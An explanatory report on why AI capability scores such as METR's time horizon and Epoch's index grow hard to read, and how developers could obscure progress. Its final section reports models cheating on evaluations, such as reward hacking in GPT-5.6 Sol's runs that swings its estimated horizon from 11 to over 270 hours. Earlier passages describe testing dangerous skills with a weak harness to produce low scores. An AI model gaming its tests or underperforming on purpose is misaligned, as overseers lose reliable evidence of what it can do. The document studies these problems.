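# Why frontier AI capability measures become hard to read, and how developers can use that to obscure progress

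## What a capability score tells an outsider

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Customers, investors, governments and independent researchers want to know what the newest models can do and how fast they are improving, and most of them can learn this only from scores. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.

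Developers run benchmarks on their own models and usually publish the results in a system card, the report on capabilities and safety released with a model. Independent evaluators retest some of these models or review the developer's evidence. Developers also use internal models that they have not released, and outsiders can test those only by invitation.

Capability scores became harder to interpret during 2025 and 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, keeps the best-known chart of progress in the field. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now warns that measurements at the upper end of the chart are unreliable with its current tasks.

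### How a score comes about

An evaluator chooses tasks, connects a model to them through software, lets it attempt them, and grades the output. All four steps affect the score.

A benchmark can separate two models only if it includes tasks that one can do and the other can't. It is saturated once the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, has fitted a curve for each benchmark relating general ability to expected score. The curves flatten near 0% and 100%, where models of very different ability get almost the same score. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones within a year or two.

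Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also spoils a test because a high score may reflect memory. An agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) can also find the answers during the test if it is allowed to search the web. Some evaluators therefore keep test material private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a ranking of models, withholds the questions of some tests and the solutions of another to make them harder to game.

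A model's harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a test. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Evaluators can reasonably give every model the same plain harness, which makes the comparison fair, or give each model the best harness available, which comes closer to showing what it can do. Comparing a score obtained one way with a score obtained the other way tells a reader very little.

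A capability score also depends on the computer used for the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model, harness and tasks constant and changed only the memory and processing power available on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could kill a run, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure problems. Raising the limits to three times the specification mostly removed these crashes. Beyond that point, the model also began to solve tasks by methods that need a lot of memory, and with no limits it scored 6 percentage points higher than under the strict ones. Top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

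A score also depends on the number of attempts. Models do not give the same answer every time, so METR runs each task six times, with a cap on the time and on the amount of text the model may produce. Tight caps and few retries lower a score. Averages are also noisy when a test has few questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the averages ran from 74% to 80%, and the test was too small to distinguish these differences from chance.

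Often a program grades the test by looking for the letter of the chosen answer or running the submitted code against a set of checks. Other tests use a second AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and decide how to score those runs.

Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own measurements. Most agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. One exception was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to settings and added that those who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt they used, which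 makes the cause hard to trace. The overall agreement is evidence against the suspicion that developers routinely inflate their scores. However, GPQA Diamond is about the easiest kind of test to rerun, since it is a short list of questions with no tools involved, so a developer who inflated a score on it would run a high risk of discovery.

### Order and distance

Suppose a test has 100 problems and 20 of them can be solved with the same trick. A model that learns the trick gains 20 points. Another model may improve just as much at mathematics in general and gain 5. The test may still rank the better model higher, but the size of the gap between their scores depends on which problems the test's designers happened to collect.

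Defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 made its scores wrong by a wide margin but left its ranking of agents usable. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and repaired them. Scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

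Two measures are also meant to show how far apart models are. One is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. No model has been tested on every benchmark, so a statistical procedure uses the available scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Success on hard benchmarks provides more information. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

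The other measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need, so the measure depends on a human baseline, the measured time or score of skilled people on the same tasks. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks and times them. If a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take these people two hours, its time horizon is two hours. The model itself may need only minutes, and the time horizon is not an estimate of how long it can work unattended. The success rate is also measured across many tasks, and the model's chance of completing a particular one may be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,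 and had mixed results on the rest.

### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 113 days later, in August. How much better was GPT-5? Epoch AI gives both models an index value in a 2026 table. METR (2026) published time horizons for both in January, along with the values from its older set of tasks. The figures in brackets are uncertainty ranges.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | Change |
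|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | 147.1 (144.4–153.0) | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | +2.9 points |
| Time horizon in minutes, new tasks, METR | 121 (74–201) | 214 (117–480) | +77% |
| Time horizon in minutes, old tasks, METR | 94 (48–165) | 138 (68–281) | +47% |

A newspaper could use this table to report that GPT-5 was either 2% or 77% better than o3. The 2% figure would be meaningless because the ECI has no true zero. The 77% figure would be accurate about task length, but most readers would think it described intelligence.

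The two measures disagree much less about GPT-5's gain than their charts suggest, though it looks tiny on one and enormous on the other. Epoch AI notes that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so 2.9 points would be 0.58 of a doubling. The rise from 94 to 138 minutes on METR's old tasks is 0.55 of a doubling, and the rise from 121 to 214 on the new ones is 0.82. The match is closer when each gain is compared with its trend. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 4.3 points in 113 days. METR's January figures show the time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, or 1.27 doublings in the same period. On either measure, GPT-5 made about two thirds of the gain that the trend would predict. With ranges as wide as those in the table, some of this agreement must be luck.

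The numbers are uncertain in other ways. Epoch AI defines GPT-5's score as exactly 150, so the gap changes whenever Epoch re-estimates o3. Another edition of the index puts o3 at 146.76, which widens the gap to 3.2 points. METR changed its harness as well as its tasks, and on the old tasks alone the new harness lowered o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 78. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its calculations, so the January values are not final. The same month, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives to its curve-fitting method would lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

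Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual scores, because the two models faced largely the same tasks, and a set of tasks that raises one model's score tends to raise the other's. Their order is therefore not in doubt just because their ranges overlap. But a researcher writing for METR (2026) about the method's limits sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

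### Whether capability has a scale

Some critics go further and argue from cases like this one that capability has no natural scale, so questions such as "how fast is AI improving?" have no numerical answer. They contrast capability with temperature, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal when converted to Fahrenheit. Nobody has shown anything similar for mathematical ability, in people or in machines. A test score roughly preserves the order of abilities but stretches some of the differences between them and shrinks others by unknown amounts.

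Adding more tests to a capability index does not resolve the objection. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal spacing comes from a statistical assumption that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, relates ability to score on every benchmark. Other curves could fit the data about as well, and they would change the distances between models while mostly preserving their order. A second problem is that designers build new benchmarks to separate the models of the time, so the tests change as models improve. METR's researcher says that the organisation mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one or two years.

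Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. To compare the time horizon with the others, Epoch took its logarithm, which turns doublings into equal steps. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A critic can reply that new tests suited to these models appeared at about the same time, and that all three measures include some of them. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change. Epoch warns that the three rising measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The finding is therefore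 good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but only weak evidence about other fields.

Defenders of measurement answer that some quantities have meaningful units, and their best example is human working time. It has a true zero, two hours are twice as long as one, and employers pay by it. METR's researcher defends the time horizon on these grounds, as a way to turn test results into something people can picture, but trusts the trend more than any single model's value. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a 50% error in one of them barely changes the estimated doubling rate.

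A score expressed in hours depends on how long people take to do the same tasks. The people METR timed lacked the background knowledge of a regular employee, so they probably took longer than an employee would. In the January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The choice of field makes a bigger difference than either of these limitations. A METR researcher reports that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work.

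Equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in capability. GPT-5's time horizon is 93 minutes longer than o3's. Counted in minutes, that gain is about four fifths of what the field gained in the two years from GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to o3, but counted in doublings it is only about a sixth. Anyone who thinks capability is proportional to task length has to accept the four-fifths figure, and hardly anyone who used these models would. The defenders are right that the time horizon measures something definite and that its trend is informative about software tasks. The critics are right that no present measure settles how large a step one model is over another. A developer can therefore make the same progress look flat or steep by choosing how to chart it, without reporting any false numbers.

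### Who can read the evidence

Outsiders may misjudge a model because nobody can interpret the measure. METR has warned of this problem with its longest time horizons. The developer may be as unsure as everyone else, in which case it isn't hiding anything.

In other cases there is an information asymmetry: the developer knows more about its models' capabilities than outsiders can find out. The clearest source is internal models. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. Published scores can also leave outsiders knowing less than the developer. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. That overall figure concealed an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women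 and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Anyone with the item-by-item results can find such a pattern, but only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full, according to an analysis the paper cites. Otherwise, readers must trust the summary or pay to repeat the work. Even an outside evaluator with special access may not be able to close the gap, because its contract may give the developer a redaction right, which is the right to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report.

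A developer with several readable results may also publish only the convenient ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores in developers' reports might be cherry-picked, so it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to the ECI.

Obscuring progress means any conduct by a developer, intentional or not, that leaves outsiders with a less accurate view of capabilities than its own evidence supports. A company that keeps its item-by-item results private out of habit obscures progress in this sense. Claiming that the company meant to mislead requires more evidence than an unreadable test, such as a favourable result published in the system card while an unfavourable one from the same week was withheld.

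Developers can benefit when people read a score as too high or too low. An inflated impression helps to win customers, who use leaderboards to choose a model, and supports the price investors will pay for shares. A low impression gives regulators less reason to act. It can also help a developer avoid its own safety requirements, since several have published policies under which a model that reaches a stated level of capability must have stronger safeguards, which can delay a release or make it more expensive. The same company can want a high reading on the product page and a low one in the chapter on dangerous capabilities. Every choice in the testing process can serve either purpose. A tailored harness and generous computing power raise a result, while a bare harness and a tight limit on attempts lower it, and each choice has an innocent justification. Epoch's comparison of GPQA scores is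 evidence against routine inflation, but it has no bearing on scores that are too low, because a developer that tests for a dangerous skill with a weak harness will publish a figure that others can reproduce with the same harness.

The events of 2025 and 2026 test three claims. The first is that models improve faster than evaluators can build tests hard enough to measure them, until even specialists cannot say what a result means. This claim would be false if new tests kept arriving in time. The second is that this makes it easier for developers to obscure progress, because a public that can no longer measure models itself depends more on what companies choose to release. Evidence for this claim has to come from cases in which a developer knew more than it published, so an unclear chart is not enough. The third is that disclosed test suites would make progress harder to obscure. A disclosed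 test suite is a common set of tests whose maintainers publish the content, method and results, either in full or in a stated part. The difficulty is contamination, because developers can train on any question that outsiders can inspect.

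## METR's time-horizon tests run out of hard tasks

In January 2026 METR increased the number of long tasks in its time-horizon tests, meaning those that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The new tasks narrowed the margin of error, but three weeks later METR published a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a wider one. By May METR was warning readers about the highest estimates on its chart. The episode is a good test of the claim that models improve faster than evaluators can build tests, because METR publishes its data and analysis code and others have reworked them.

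### From human times to a curve

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For the paper, METR used two collections of software and research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter tasks.

METR first sets a human baseline for each task. It pays contractors to attempt the task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. METR leaves out failed attempts, although a task that half the people fail is presumably harder than the other half's times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, found that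 taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Next, METR's staff try the model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it on the larger test set and review any runs that look like cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The cheating review later caused a separate dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

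The last step turns all these successes and failures into one number. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and that it falls along an S-shaped logistic curve. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

When a task is as long as the horizon, h/t is 1, its logarithm is 0, and p is one half. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so a task a quarter as long as the horizon is two doublings below it. The parameter β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's record.

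Any two points on a model's curve are enough to work out β. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two for that model on METR's old tasks: 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(p/(1−p)) = β · log2(h/t)

where p/(1−p) is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln(4) is 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a β of 0.405, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

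The curve is so shallow that tasks have to be less than a tenth as long for Opus 4.5's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single straight line fitted to such data is probably too shallow for long tasks, and estimates for the models with the longest horizons depend heavily on its slope.

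### Five tasks at the top of the range

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and so few tasks can establish little. As a simplified illustration, which is not METR's procedure, suppose that all five take exactly 16 hours and that an evaluator calculates a model's horizon from them alone, with β fixed at 0.405.

A model that solves three of the five tasks has odds of 3 to 2. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, the same as β, so the horizon is one doubling above 16 hours, at 32 hours (less than one working week). Solving a fourth task raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the horizon to 171 hours (more than four working weeks), which is 3.42 doublings above 16 hours.

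| 16-hour tasks solved, out of five | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 8 hours |
| 3 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 171 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit |

A model can easily solve the extra task by luck. A model whose true horizon is 32 hours has a 60% chance of solving each 16-hour task. If the five results are independent, it will solve exactly three tasks only 35% of the time and four or all five 34% of the time.

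The estimate depends heavily on β, the slope of the assumed curve, so any flaw in that curve affects the result. If β were twice as large, four solved tasks would imply a horizon of 52 hours instead of 171. More tasks would make the estimate steadier, but it would remain imprecise. With fifty 16-hour tasks, a model that solved 30 would get a horizon of 32 hours, and one more success would raise it only to 37. But chance would still make the estimate vary, with about two out of three results falling between roughly 20 and 53 hours.

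METR's real procedure is steadier because it fits all the tasks together, and a model's record on shorter tasks restrains the curve. It is still very sensitive. In Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (His starting figure is higher than the 12 hours that METR's chart showed by then, probably because METR had corrected its calculations in March.)

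Sparse data also make the measure easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out, when Opus 4.5 was new, that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most. It argued that a developer could train a model on material resembling METR's machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and that the model's horizon would be noticeably longer if it solved one or two more of the 14. It gave no evidence that any developer has done this.

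### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

METR estimates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing tasks, families of similar tasks and runs at random from its results, recalculating the horizon each time, and reporting the range that contains most of the answers. On the old tasks, it estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with a range of 110 to 1,268. METR thought the upper end, more than 20 hours, was likely noise from limited data. With the enlarged task set of January 2026, it estimated the same model's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The top of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

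The improvement did not carry over to the next model. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, so the top was now 5.5 times the estimate. That range runs from part of a working day to more than a week and a half of work. David Rein of METR wrote publicly that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

The estimate was also twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Lee thinks Opus 4.6 was clearly the better model but that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident. This uncertainty makes the chart much less useful, because people read it mainly for its trend. Even if the long-run trend holds, readers who want to know whether something changed in the last three months have to rely on these noisy points.

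On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day it posted a warning, which it still shows beside the chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes enthusiasts on social media asking whether AI was "taking off". The measurement could not settle that question, because "at least 16 hours" could mean a small step beyond Opus 4.6 or several doublings.

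METR itself published the wide ranges and the warning, and Anthropic could not have gotten a more precise estimate from the same five tasks. But Anthropic also had evidence about Mythos Preview from its own tests and its employees' use, and outsiders had more reason to want that evidence once they could no longer rely on METR's chart.

### What longer tasks cost

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. According to Lee, the hardest ones in METR's 2026 set take people about 30 hours, such as repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's time on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

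Even a modest extension of the task set would be a large project. Adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, and timing two people on every task, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. That would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, not counting higher pay for specialists or payment for failed attempts, which yield no usable times. Staff would also have to invent the tasks, write the scoring programs, and check that neither people nor models can pass by a trick.

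Time is probably a bigger problem than money. Over the past two years the horizon has doubled about every three to four months, so if METR takes half a year to build tasks twice as long as its current longest, they may be out of date by the time they are finished. For most long tasks, METR uses experts' estimates instead of measured times, which saves months but leaves the exact length of the tasks uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every model's horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would hardly change, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. It would change if METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test that possibility without more data from METR.

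Developers also run short of hard tasks in their own tests. At the time of Opus 4.6, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Tests alone had shown that earlier models fell short of this threshold, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold, and they said it did not.

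The researchers used the model and knew the job, so their answer is better evidence than a score on a saturated test. But there were only sixteen of them, and they worked for the company whose release was in question. The survey does not show that Anthropic obscured anything, since the company disclosed how it had reached its conclusion and there is no sign that its staff privately believed something else. Still, once the tests ran out of hard tasks, only Anthropic could supply evidence on this threshold. Outside evaluators can repeat a test if they have access to the model, but they have no comparable way to repeat a survey about a job that exists only inside the company.

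### The update of November 2026

METR responded to its shortage of tasks on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. On tasks that a program can check, the exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,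 and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures fit the earlier record. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's estimates from its January set of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week in a little over six months, which is about the interval between Opus 4.6 and the models of late summer. A 40-hour horizon is also within the range METR gave Opus 4.6 in February, so results on the old tasks could not rule out that Opus 4.6 was already at the level METR now reports for its successors.

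METR's chart was therefore unreadable at the top for about six months, from the warning in May to the update in November. A harder set of tasks did then yield a figure, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that tests cannot keep up. But the new tasks came after at least one more generation of models, and the length of a week-long task is an estimate open to the errors that ErnestScribbler describes.

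METR also tried some tasks that no program can score. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Reports of the design results differ slightly. Newsroom America says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar. Most likely, the best designs have come close to what METR would accept, but its staff still wouldn't use them. In either case, the models improved over the year but can't yet ease the shortage of good tests by designing new ones.

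The time horizon's tasks tend to overstate the ability of models that developers have trained on automatically checked answers, a bias that open-ended tasks avoid. But a test of judgment needs human judges, who are slow and expensive and tend to disagree. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, called the more creative tests a welcome change and said much more work was needed.

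### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the whole discussion starts from the wrong tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's update, compares forecasts based on the time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 on how their own staff use AI. Naam reports that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allows for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for software tools that failed. Naam estimates that the forecasts are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

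OpenAI's data show a large gap between the time horizon on its research tasks and the one METR measures. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Using METR's formula with the middle of each band and the β of Opus 4.5, both October figures imply a rough 50% horizon of about two hours. The models in METR's November update have a horizon of about 40 hours, twenty times as long.

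Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are partly due to comparing against forecasts instead of METR's measurements. The ratios imply that Naam compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with a forecast of about 9 hours, and Google's 9 minutes with one of about 6 hours. Both forecasts are extrapolated from models' scores on a capability index. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. Compared with that figure, the gaps would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, which are still very large.

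Another part of these gaps comes from whose time is used to define a task's length. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's contractors, who lack an employee's background knowledge. If OpenAI's estimates of human time are for its own researchers, who know the code and the project, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to a factor of three or four.

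Whatever remains probably comes from the difference between clean and messy tasks. METR has reported that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it. Witkin makes this objection at length in *Against the METR graph*, drawing on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them, they involve no other agents, resources are seldom limited, and few have penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

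Human time may not be the right scale for some kinds of work. METR's note on the method's limits mentions that OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success. Price should be a decent stand-in for hours, and METR's researcher does not know why the relationship failed. Success rates in OpenAI's internal data also vary by type of work, so a single horizon for "research at OpenAI" would average over large differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, along with continuing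 trouble with research judgment and planning experiments.

Naam's second claim, that real-world progress is much slower than forecast, is harder to assess. It rests on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. From March to October, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled. These findings are compatible because an 80% horizon depends on how reliably agents do short tasks, and agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they assign. They will probably give harder problems to an agent they trust more, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. Readers can't separate that effect from slow progress using OpenAI's headline percentages.

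Naam is right that a working week on METR's measure should not be read as a week of an OpenAI researcher's work, and METR says much the same. Judging by a horizon of 9 or 16 minutes, these companies have plenty of work that the models can't do. But evaluators are still short of hard tasks that they can score consistently, time against people and keep private.

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI and Google can observe the plentiful kind of task every day. Naam's case against the public chart relies entirely on figures the companies chose to publish, from tasks no outsider has seen. Naam complains that Anthropic had released nothing as detailed, so the critique barely covers one of the leading developers.

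### A new test with a top score of 12%

Another reply to METR's difficulty is that evaluators can still build harder tests with enough effort. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released one called GDPx on 2 November 2026. According to Under30CEO, the best model scored 12%.

GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, law and finance. Fourteen specialist partners supplied the tasks. Each task places the model in a simulated workplace, usually for up to eight hours, and the model has to find the information it needs. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the relevant facts are scattered through about 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis contrasts this with GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. Each model attempts a task three times, its score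 is its average success per attempt, and every field counts equally.

The result shows that good tests are still possible. It also supports Naam and Witkin, since much of the difficulty seems to come from messiness that METR's cleaner tasks leave out.

GDPx also has weaknesses as a measure of progress. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law, so its scores there currently show little except that the tasks are too hard. Some low scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment do not reflect ability, because some models' safety filters blocked work on those tasks. An overall score of 12% cannot be converted into human time, so a rise to 24% would not show whether models could now do tasks twice as long or had learned to search large folders.

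GDPx may not stay hard for long either. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, appeared in early 2025 with a top score of 13.4%, close to GDPx's starting score. Lee reports that the best model had reached 44.7% by April 2026. If GDPx scores rise similarly, they will be most informative during 2027, and its designers will need harder tasks soon afterwards.

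## GPT-5.6 Sol: one evaluation, three results

A time horizon also depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which the model cheats. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. Marking those runs as failures lowered the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Seven months later, scoring cheating runs the same way had a much larger effect on the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, lowering it from over 270 hours to 11.3 hours.

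METR (2026) published the Sol evaluation on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. It gave three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

### What OpenAI supplied and what METR counts as cheating

OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers and ordinary users do not see. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its programming harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside four developers.

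METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR changes a score. METR detected more cheating in Sol's runs than in those of any public model it had tested with the same harness. It did not publish the rate and cautioned that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

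The count also depends on what an evaluator treats as cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, and *Incident-Arena* (2026), in which agents repair faults, both give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, and 0.85 marks a deliberate attempt to pass the checks without doing the work. *Incident-Arena* also counts successful attempts separately. A "cheating rate" could refer to any of these, and the loosest definition always gives the highest figure.

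### Three ways to score the same runs

| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At the doubling rate in METR's January figures, that is about 13 months of progress. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

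Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. This tends to underestimate ability, because the model sometimes takes a shortcut on a task it could have done. Scoring cheating as success tends to overestimate ability, because it assumes either that the model could have done the task honestly or that getting round the task is just as good.

Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gives a fair estimate only if its honest runs on a task are representative of how it would have done in the others without cheating. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of the excluded runs, and the estimate comes out too high.

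A made-up example shows how strongly these assumptions affect the result. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is two in six if cheating counts as failure, two in three if the evaluator drops those runs, and five in six if cheating counts as success. METR's curve is so shallow that these rates imply horizons of 5, 52 and 251 hours, using METR's formula and the slope for Opus 4.5.

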